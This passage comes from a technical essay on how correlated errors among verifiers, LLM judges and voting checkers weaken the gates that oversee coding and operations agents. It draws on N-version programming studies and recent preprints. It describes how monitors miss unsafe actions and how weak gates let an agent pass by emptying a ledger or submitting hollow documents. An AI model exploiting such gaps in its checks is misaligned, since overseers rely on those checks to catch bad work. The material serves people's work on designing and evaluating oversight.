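In the Beta column, the seven checks that were enough for the 20-module migration give it an 88% chance of success instead of 97%. With unlimited checks the chance is 92%, still short of the target. (Both figures assume that false rejections stay independent.)

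A higher cut-off can help here, though it can't help with a complete blind spot. If three quarters of the checks must accept, A tends to the share of bad segments with x above 0.75, which is 0.8%. The migration's chance of success then approaches 99%, but for 2,000 modules it would be only about 42%.

The mathematics comes from research on aircraft software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) let the share of programs that fail vary from input to input. They proved that independently written programs fail independently only if this share is the same for practically all inputs. Keeping the teams apart is therefore not enough, because some inputs are hard for all of them.

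In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, all programs are right on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. A single program fails twice in 10,000 runs on average. Getting the majority's failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures gives five. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent this distribution because there were hardly any data from which to estimate one.

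They also found cases where adding versions makes the system worse. In one, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions. Adding versions reduces failures on inputs that fewer than half of programs get wrong and increases failures on inputs that more than half get wrong. Up to seven versions the reduction is larger, and beyond seven the increase is larger. On average, a majority vote is never worse than a single version if inputs that 70% of programs get wrong are no more common than inputs that 30% get wrong, and the same holds for every other pair of shares equally far above and below one half. The Beta example meets this condition.

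### Requiring every check to accept

If the gate requires all k checks to accept, a bad segment passes with probability xᵏ, and A is the average of xᵏ over all bad segments. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a preprint by Jiangang Han, analyses this case. Each check removes mainly the bad segments that are easy to catch, so those that remain are harder for the next check to catch. With the Beta distribution above, the first check accepts 20% of bad segments, the second accepts 36% of those that passed the first, and the sixth accepts 64% of those that passed the first five.

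If the checks are independent, the chance A that all k of them pass a bad segment falls exponentially, as 0.2ᵏ. Han shows that if x, the chance that a check passes a given bad segment, follows a Beta distribution, A falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, where b is the distribution's second parameter, here 3.2. With ten checks A is 0.0019, whereas independence predicts one in ten million. A still tends to zero as checks are added, because hardly any bad segments have x close to 1. The limit for a majority vote is 0.080, because the majority eventually passes every bad segment with x above one half. Requiring unanimity eventually stops all of those segments except the ones that always pass.

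The slower decline changes how the number of checks grows with task length. Suppose p is 0.95, the target is 95%, and the checks never reject good work. A unanimous gate then needs the following number of checks.

| Segments | Independent checks | Beta, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 125 |

In the last column, a task ten times longer needs about twice as many checks per gate, whereas with independent checks it needs only one or two more. The total number of checks grows roughly as n to the power 1.3.

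Han's preprint also covers the case in which some errors always pass. If the checks never reject good work, acceptances can multiply the odds that a segment is good by at most 1/c, however many there are. With c = 0.02, the odds for an agent with p = 0.7 rise from 2.3 to at most 117, which corresponds to the same floor of 0.0085 on q.

Real checkers sometimes reject good work, and requiring unanimity makes the agent redo more of it. With the migration's r of 0.10 and the Beta distribution, requiring all five checks to pass gives a 98% probability that all 20 modules are good, at about 1.8 conversions per module. No simple majority can reach that probability under this correlation. Ten checks raise it above 99%, but the agent then has to convert each module three times on average.

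If a module must pass every check, adding checks eventually makes the accepted work worse. A bad module that has passed 28 checks passes the next one with probability 0.90, the same as a good module. After that, each check removes a larger share of the good modules than of the bad ones. This would hardly matter in practice, because the agent would by then need about 20 conversions per module.

The turning point can come much earlier when the chance of acceptance also varies between good segments. In an example from the preprint, the agent is right half the time, and a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Accepted work is right 69% of the time after one check and 79% after five, but only 62% after 20. The independence formula predicts more than 99.9% after ten. All of Han's data are synthetic, so the preprint shows what correlation can do but not how strong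 it is among real checkers.

### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarize correlation is to convert m correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let ρ be the correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same bad segment. In the model above, it is the variance of x divided by a(1 − a). If ρ is the same for every pair, the share of accepting votes has variance

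a(1 − a) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m.

Independent votes would have variance a(1 − a)/m, so the effective number of votes is

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The equivalent number of independent checks never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the checks' errors. With ρ = 0.2, 15 checks are equivalent to 3.9 independent ones, 51 are equivalent to 4.6, and no number is equivalent to more than five. *Odds Law* points out that with ρ = 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

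But the formula matches only the variance of the vote share, while a gate depends on how often that share crosses the cut-off. Five independent checks with a = 0.2 have an A of 0.058, below the Beta model's limit of 0.080. Other distributions with the same mean and correlation have very different limits, as the next table shows.

| How x varies (mean 0.2, ρ = 0.2) | Limit of A, simple majority | Limit of A, three-quarters cut-off |
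|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for half of bad segments, 0.38 for the other half | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for 4.8%, 0.16 for the rest | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Beta distribution | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| 0.51 for 25%, 0.10 for the rest | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first row, no bad segment fools more than half of the checkers, so correlation only increases the number of votes needed to reach a given accuracy. In the last row, a large majority vote is worse than a single check. A team therefore cannot tell from a and ρ alone whether more votes will help, even if it measures both perfectly. The theorem on correlated voting in *Odds Law* makes the same distinction. The vote's error rate has a floor only if voters are more likely to be wrong than right in some circumstances.

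The preprint *Maestro Order* simulates this floor. Each voter is right 60% of the time, and each vote depends partly on a random factor that all voters share and partly on one specific to that voter. With independent voters, the majority's reliability would approach 1 as the committee grew. Instead, it levels off near 0.85 when the shared factor has a strength of 0.05, and near 0.71 when the strength is 0.2. The theoretical limits are 0.87 and 0.71, and the largest simulated committee, with 255 voters, had not quite reached the first.

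The strengths 0.05 and 0.2 are correlations between hidden scores. A vote records only which side of a threshold the score falls on, so the correlation between votes is lower, about 0.03 and 0.13. A vote correlation of 0.03, which a small study could easily miss, is enough to leave a large committee wrong 13% of the time. This happens because the members are barely better than a coin flip, so a small shared shift in their scores lowers most members' chance of being right below one half.

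The formula for the effective number of votes works well in this simulation. Correlations of 0.03 and 0.13 correspond to about 32 and 8 independent voters, whose majority vote would be right about 87% and 71% of the time if ties were broken at random. The formula is a fair guide when x varies smoothly around its average, but a poor one when a few segments differ greatly from the rest.

### Unanimous votes can be the least reliable

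*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) models nine agents that vote on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is wrong 20% of the time, except in the 10% of cases where a shared failure, such as a misleading source, raises every agent's error rate to 80%. These shared failures raise the majority's overall error rate from 1.96% to 11.57%. Even an unlimited number of agents would only lower that rate to 10%, because the majority would still be wrong whenever a shared failure occurred.

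If the shared failure raises the error rate to 90% instead of 80%, the majority is wrong 11.75% of the time overall but 24.28% of the time when it is unanimous. This is because at least one of nine voters usually dissents under ordinary conditions, while a severe shared failure often leads all nine to make the same mistake. When errors are independent, a larger margin always means a more reliable verdict. In the migration, a module that passed five to none was bad once in 35,000 cases with independent errors, but is bad about once in 560 with a 2% blind spot.

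Shared errors affect where an extra check is most useful. Krishnamaneni and Kurni add a verifier that errs only 2% of the time and can overrule about a quarter of the votes. The table gives the final error rates.

| Error rate during a shared failure | Verifier checks close votes | Verifier checks random votes | Verifier checks where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
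| 90% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

Close votes are the best ones to check under the milder failure, but under the more severe one, checking them is worse than choosing at random, and the best policy starts with the unanimous votes. The verifier also must not share the failure. If it is always wrong when the shared failure occurs, checking every case under the milder failure leaves an error rate of 11.80%, slightly higher than the vote alone.

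These are exact calculations from invented error rates, and no language model was tested. They are still a reason for caution about the weighted and sequential votes described earlier, in which a run of acceptances counts as strong evidence. If the checkers share a faulty specification, three acceptances may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

### When checkers miss different errors

Dependence can also work in a gate's favor. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory of Eckhardt and Lee to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. What is hard under one method may be easy under another. For two checkers, let x₁ and x₂ be their chances of accepting a particular bad segment. Over all bad segments, both accept with probability

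a₁a₂ + Cov(x₁, x₂).

The covariance is positive if the same segments tend to be hard for both checkers, and both then accept more often than independence predicts. It is negative if segments that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent checkers.

For two checkers of the same kind, the covariance is the variance of x, which cannot be negative. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.58%. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together with probability 0.0034%, but the actual probability is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

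In the migration, suppose half of all bad modules contain a calculation error and half have a structural fault. A test suite accepts 5% of the first kind and 35% of the second, while a model that reads the code accepts 35% of the first and 5% of the second. Each accepts 20% of bad modules overall. Two independent checks with that rate would both accept 4% of bad modules. The test suite and the model both accept 1.75%, while two test suites of the same quality would both accept 6.25%.

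The advantage carries over to votes. A gate that requires three acceptances from four independent checks has an A of 2.7%. If two of the checks are test suites and two are readers, and they err independently on each particular module, A falls to 1.3%. If all four checks are of the same kind, A rises to 6.3%. The average false-accept rate per check is 20% in all three cases.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to ways of finding faults in a single program, which is closer to what a gate does. They thought forced diversity was more likely to bring a real benefit there than among separately written programs, since people can aim different techniques at different kinds of faults. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate methods for certain systems that fail only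 if every version fails, but for a two-out-of-three majority vote they found no simple rule that works without conditions nobody can verify in practice.

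## How often real checkers err together

A year after Eckhardt and Lee published their theory, researchers ran a large experiment to count how often independently written programs fail on the same input. Researchers have since made similar measurements on language models, mostly with exam questions and short judging tasks. In nearly all of these measurements, errors coincide far more often than they would if they were independent.

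### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a separately written and heavily tested reference program.

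Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson traced these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, because the specification was clear on both points. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred in programs from both universities.

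Voting would still have helped a lot. By the published counts, a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs fails on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million. A majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time, because no more than eight programs failed on any input. This is the benign kind of correlation described earlier, which only raises the number of votes needed.

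The correlation between two programs' failures is only about 0.018, so three programs count as 2.9 under the formula for effective votes. Yet two programs failed together 36 times as often as independence predicts. When errors are rare, a tiny correlation can account for almost all of the joint failures. A gate that must let through very few bad segments can therefore let through far more than its target allows, even if its checkers' errors look almost uncorrelated.

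### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They called the students' work casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

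Knight and Leveson answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They say their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Counting identical faults also does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated. They add that they never claimed N-version programming doesn't work, only that failures were not independent for this particular problem.

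A later study led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), supports Knight and Leveson. The team included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, it tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Voting among three programs nevertheless lowered the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

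The critics may still have been right that a stricter development process would reduce shared failures, but Knight and Leveson noted that no controlled experiment had tested this. Experiments may be unable to settle the question at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming independence when failures are that rare.

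### Nine judges with the weight of two

Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program and extra verdicts. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with N-version programming again. In a single-author preprint, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how many effective votes nine judges provide.

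The panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which come from seven developers. Each judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two hypotheses. For these three datasets, the right answer is the one most of 100 human annotators chose. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses, and the right answers are fixed.

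Kohli marked every answer as right or wrong, computed the error correlation for each of the 36 pairs of judges, and put the average into the formula for effective votes.

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
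| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own pattern of mistakes but votes independently. To allow for some items being harder than others, Kohli sorted the items in the three language datasets into thirds by how much the human annotators disagreed and estimated the judges' mistakes separately in each third. On MNLI the real panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than predicted. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they voted independently. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time instead of the predicted 0.02%.

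Most of the benefit came from the first few judges. On MNLI, five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average and nine provided 2.18. At the same correlation, an unlimited number would provide 2.56. Removing a judge improved accuracy in six of nine cases, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

Reweighting the votes did little to close the gap. Weighting judges by accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers for a sample, raised the score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that estimates each judge's mistakes from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%. On AlphaNLI the same method closed 10.5% of the gap, the best stable result on any dataset. Weights that also took the correlations into account closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. The log-odds weights derived earlier are optimal only for independent verdicts,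 so they don't solve the problem either. The best single judge did better, but identifying it requires knowing the right answers.

Some of the shared "errors" on the language datasets are really disputes about the right answer. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and these made up 36 of the 51 items that every MNLI judge got wrong. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's wrong answer. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it had the fewest on RewardBench, where the answers are fixed.

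The control for difficulty is also incomplete. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the MNLI gap to difficulty, or 13.5% with ten groups of items instead of three. But these estimates use human disagreement to measure difficulty, and it is an imperfect guide to what language models find hard. An item can be easy for people and hard for every model, in which case the judges might still err independently on that item, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. This makes no difference for a gate, because the hard segments can't be identified in advance.

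If the migration's checkers had an error correlation of 0.39 on bad modules, with a = 0.20 and a Beta distribution as before, even a majority vote with unlimited checks would accept 14.7% of bad modules. The probability that all 20 modules are good would then be 86%, which is above the 79% for a single check but below the 95% target. Requiring three quarters of the checks to accept would raise it to 94.5%. These numbers hold only for the Beta distribution.

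### Repeated calls and different prompts

Asking the same model again is the easiest way to get another vote, and probably the least useful. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ran 30 coding agents on the same 55 real software issues. They used two of Anthropic's Claude models, the stronger Sonnet and the weaker Haiku 4.5, with three kinds of feedback between rounds of revision, and repeated each combination five times. They counted an issue as solved if at least 60% of the repository's own tests passed.

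At least half of the 30 agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, so a majority vote would have failed on 42% of the tasks (95% interval 29% to 55%). The count was still 23 when success required passing every test. On at least one task, all 30 agents failed.

That figure mixes a strong model with a weak one, so the results within each model show dependence more clearly. For both models, a majority vote of 15 agents failed about as often as the average agent. The average Sonnet agent failed on 14.7% of tasks, and the majority failed on 14.5%. If the agents had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about 0.05%. For Haiku, the average was 56.5% and the majority 54.5%.

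Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that their pool is close to the weakest possible test of diversity. They sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers more alike. The feedback instructions had no detectable effect on the success rate, though the experiment was too small to rule one out. The agents also solved tasks rather than checking each other's work, so the vote is a count of successes and failures. One model's 15 readings of the same code may be less alike than its 15 attempts at writing it.

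Kohli also varied the prompts, but gave each new version to the whole panel. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and made the panel less accurate. These tests show that the wording did not cause the correlation between models, but they do not measure how much one model's verdicts would differ across several prompts.

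### Models from the same and from different developers

Using another model from the same developer somewhat reduces the overlap in errors, and switching to a different developer often reduces it surprisingly little beyond that. The table gives some of Kohli's error correlations on MNLI.

| Pair of judges | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (both OpenAI) | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout (both Meta) | 0.44 |
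| Average pair from different developers | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 |

Only two pairs come from the same developer, so the difference of 0.05 between the averages is uncertain. On RewardBench the difference was 0.11. The range among pairs from different developers is much larger, so a team learns little about overlap from the developers' names. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the panel had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for panels of seven.

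*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many more models, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random wrong choices would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random wrong choices.

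Sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and by 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could identify only on Hugging Face, raised it by 7.6. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, models from the same developer were not reliably more alike than models from different developers. In the most striking case on HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

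Weaker panel members can also outvote a strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This agreement on wrong options is better evidence of correlated errors than the majority's lower accuracy, which could also occur if errors were independent.

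One small study found no shared failures. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested triple redundancy on reading a chemical's hazard codes from saved European Chemicals Agency pages, with the agency's record as the ground truth. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B each read the pages for nine substances ten times, and the system kept every code that a majority reported.

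All the failures occurred on the seven substances with more than one hazard code. On those substances, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. The vote failed once, in a run where a server error had removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models therefore had to agree, and one of them left out a code. Overall, the vote failed much less often than the two weaker models but did not improve on GPT-5-mini.

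If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, they should have failed together in about three runs. They never failed in the same run, but this is weak evidence that models from different developers have different blind spots. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's came from three others. With so few substances, the two models' failures would fall on different ones by chance with probability 4/7. Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated the effect of shared causes of failure, but they assumed the strength of those causes rather than measuring it.

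### Do stronger models err together more?

In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models more often choose the same wrong answer when both err. On HELM, two models of average accuracy did so on 60% of their shared errors. The regression estimate rises to about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, a much larger effect than that of sharing a developer. On Hugging Face, the corresponding increase was five points, slightly less than the effect of a shared developer. Kim and colleagues add that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

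Part of this effect could come from faulty answer keys. If the key to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the benchmark will count that as a shared error. The questions that strong models still get wrong may also more often include one especially tempting wrong option. The leaderboards cover models that are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in models from late 2026.

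Kohli's results fit the same pattern only loosely. Choosing the best judge from each developer increased the overlap in errors, but Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, which made the most similar errors, were not the most accurate judges on MNLI. In the experiment with coding agents, voting produced almost no gain for either the strong or the weak Claude model. Even the most experienced real-time programmer among Knight and Leveson's students made several mistakes that others also made.

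A stronger panel can still be the better choice because it misses fewer bad segments. Kohli's judges had slightly fewer effective votes on RewardBench than on MNLI, but their majority was right 93% of the time on RewardBench and 72% on MNLI. Adding more strong checkers, however, probably helps less than their individual error rates suggest.

### From exam questions to agent segments

A gate's reliability depends on how often its checkers accept the same bad segment, and none of these experiments measured that on an agent's work. Kim and colleagues' 60% is particularly easy to misuse. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. An accept-or-reject check has only one wrong verdict, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree. For such checks, the useful figure is how often both are wrong.

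The 60% does apply to a checker that solves the problem itself and accepts the agent's answer if it matches its own. Suppose the checker is also wrong on half of the questions that the agent got wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it accepts 30% of the agent's wrong answers, compared with 17% if they matched only by chance among three wrong options. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used models as judges in this way. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and the overestimate was often largest for models from its own developer.

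Kohli's judging tasks are closer to what a gate does. His correlations cover all items, whereas a gate's false-accept rate depends only on the bad ones. The overlap remained when he grouped items by their right answer, with the effective number of votes ranging from 1.85 to 2.40. Checkers that only read an agent's code and explanation may well behave similarly. Their errors could overlap even more, because a bad segment that reaches the gate usually contains a mistake that at least one language model treated as plausible.

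Unlike these short texts, code is something a checker can run. A test that compares old and new invoices can catch a rounding error even if every model that reads the code misses it, as long as the expected amounts are right. Kohli also cautions that the correlation may be different in code review. For checkers that only read, it would be prudent to assume a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 until it has been measured on the agent's own mistakes, and to expect little benefit from adding a sixth or seventh model.

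## Making checks less alike and measuring their error rates

When two checkers accept the same bad module, they often share something, such as the model, the agent's explanation of its work, an outdated specification or a stale copy of the data. A team can vary each of these, but each change removes only the errors from that cause.

### What can differ between checks

| What differs | Shared cause it removes | What it leaves |
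|---|---|---|
| Model | mistakes peculiar to one model | mistakes most models make, wrong specifications, stale data |
| Context shown | deference to the agent's explanation, or gaps in what one checker saw | errors in whatever all checkers still see |
| Property examined | the same lapse of attention | faults outside every assigned property |
| Evidence consulted | stale or wrong data from one source | faults upstream of all sources, misreading of good data |
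| Kind of checker | misjudgements typical of language models | a wrong requirement that the test, proof or person also relies on |

Most of these changes would not expose a wrong specification, such as the earlier one with an old tax rate. A test suite compares invoices with the specification, and a proof checker confirms that the code implements it. Only a check against the specification's sources, such as the customer's request or the published tax rate, can expose the mistake. A person can make this check too, but not if they are given only the specification.

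*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Of the 150 errors, a new session of Opus 4.6 found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, while two Opus 4.6 sessions together found 64. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair missed 65 errors, compared with the 54 expected if the two models' misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

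A reviewer that detects more errors can still be less useful. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers detected the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

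**Context.** Many teams review in a fresh session so that the checker does not defend the agent's reasoning. Song's earlier preprint, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), argued for this, but the advantage was small and not significant when Song reanalysed the data. A fresh session can also leave out information the checker needs.

In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 software designs and gave some reviewers the conversation in which a developer had agreed the design with an agent. When the document left out a decision, reviewers with the conversation caught the omission 94.8% of the time, and those without it 62.4%. When the document contradicted a requirement that appeared only in the conversation, reviewers with the conversation caught 98.3% of the defects and those without it caught 0.2%, but Farrag had selected these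 defects to be invisible in the document. Both groups found about 88% of the defects that were visible in the document, so the conversation did not make reviewers noticeably less critical.

Repeating the review did little to make up for the missing context. The reviewer without the conversation overlooked 43 of the 141 missing decisions in all three of its runs. If its errors had been independent across runs, we would expect that number to be seven or eight. Farrag is the sole author, and language models wrote the conversations and judged the results, but the gap is far too large for judging errors to explain. At least one checker in the migration should therefore see the customer's original request.

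Checkers can also differ in the property they check, with one looking only at rounding and another only at access rights. A majority vote then no longer works, because the access checker hasn't checked the rounding. Each checker needs a veto, and their false rejections add up. Specialisation doesn't always help either. In Farrag's experiment, a Google plugin with five specialised review stages found 45% of the defects in nine minutes, while a single reviewer found 50% in under two.

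**Kind of checker.** *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that tests, file inspection and proof tools supply evidence beyond the agent's own wording. A proof checker removes almost all reasoning errors but doesn't check whether the theorem states the right requirement. A test suite covers only the cases somebody thought of. People can question the requirement, though they are slow and get tired.

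### Another model or another source of data

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, varied the checking model and its data source separately. Agents in a simulation proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing a database's structure, and an action went ahead only if two checks approved it. The first check used a small model, Qwen3-4B, which read data from the same upstream source as the agent. On its own, this check approved 75% of unsafe actions. The table shows what a second check added.

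| Second check | Unsafe actions approved | If the two checks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% | 57% |
| Other model, same source | 62.9% | 48% |
| Same model, fresh source | 33.3% | 28% |
| Other model, fresh source | 22.9% | 19% |

Asking the same model again barely helped, using a different model helped somewhat, and using a fresh source helped much more. Part of the fresh source's advantage came from better data, since Qwen3-4B approved only 37% of unsafe actions when it read that source alone. The researchers chose how often each source went stale, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over to other systems.

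Having one check read a fresh source prevents more errors than adding another check on the old source, provided the two sources can fail separately. When the shared source was stale, a vote of two different models approved 82% of unsafe actions if both models read that source, and 7% if one of them read a fresh source instead. When both sources were out of date, the vote that used two sources still approved 41%.

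The checker must also be able to use the data it reads. On questions about financial tables, Qwen3-4B approved 17% of wrong answers when it saw a corrupted table and 20% when it saw the correct one. In the main experiment, fresh data also made both models reject more good actions. The false-reject rate rose from 12% to 27% for Qwen3-4B and from 31% to 63% for Phi-4-mini.

Two sources with different names may draw on the same database. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, argues that the number of independent origins of the evidence matters, rather than the number of agents reporting it. Filtering out similar reports is a poor substitute for knowing those origins, so a gate needs a record of where each piece of data came from.

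Data can also change after the last check. Zheng and colleagues tested this on a real database by letting another program alter the data just before the agent acted. In 36 such episodes, every gate that relied only on models let through the same 12 unsafe actions. When the database enforced a rule as part of the write, it blocked every unsafe action in all 216 episodes of the experiment, but only if the rule covered every condition.

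### Rules that did not help

The rule-based gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* raised an airline agent's success rate by 12 percentage points, but an audit of five candidate gates found large differences between them.

| Gate | Rejections | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% |
| Basic-economy fares | 18 | 83% |
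| Fixed number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. Removing any of the others raised it, even the passenger gate, which had been right all nine times. Stopping a forbidden action helps only if the agent then finds a permitted way to finish. On one task, a gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five runs.

In a retail test, the tools already refused most forbidden changes, so the gates had few left to block. Success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, largely because a faulty gate blocked corrected attempts. On a third benchmark, the gate was never triggered in 200 tasks. Such gates also need rules that a program can check using the records, such as whether a ticket is refundable. The researchers wrote and tested the airline gates on the same tasks, so the gates' accuracy on new tasks is uncertain.

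If one of these gates crashed, the action went ahead. When a check can't run, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* instead reports it as "not verified" and doesn't count it in the work's favor. This is safer when the agent can't undo a step.

### Estimating error rates with planted faults

The audit shows how often a rejection was right, but a gate's designer needs *a* and *r*. To estimate them, a team can take converted modules it knows are good, plant a fault in a copy of each, and run every checker on both versions. The share of faulty copies that a checker accepts estimates *a*, and the share of good originals it rejects estimates *r*.

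The team should keep every individual verdict, because the vote alone does not reveal joint errors. Suppose two checkers each accept 40 of 200 faulty modules, and both accept the same 20. Independence predicts eight. The correlation between their errors is

(20/200 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.375.

If all seven checkers in a stack accept the same eight faulty modules, the rate at which they all miss a fault is about 4% for this set of faults, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%.

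These estimates depend heavily on who invents the faults. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, tested the gates in a catalogue of 69 small agent tasks, from bookkeeping to legal clauses. To keep the faults from favoring the gates, they barred the program that created them from reading the gates' code. Their tests exposed 47 defects. One bookkeeping gate required only that debits equal credits and every transaction have a category, so an agent could pass by emptying the ledger.

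After repairs, the gates accepted none of 171 faulty results. Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the same gates on a new family of faults, and the gates accepted 14 of 60, or 23% (95% interval 14% to 35%). The first family of faults emptied whole files or filled them with meaningless text, while the second kept headings, field names and function names but removed the content. For example, the gates accepted a data-processing agreement that had all its clause headings but no text under them.

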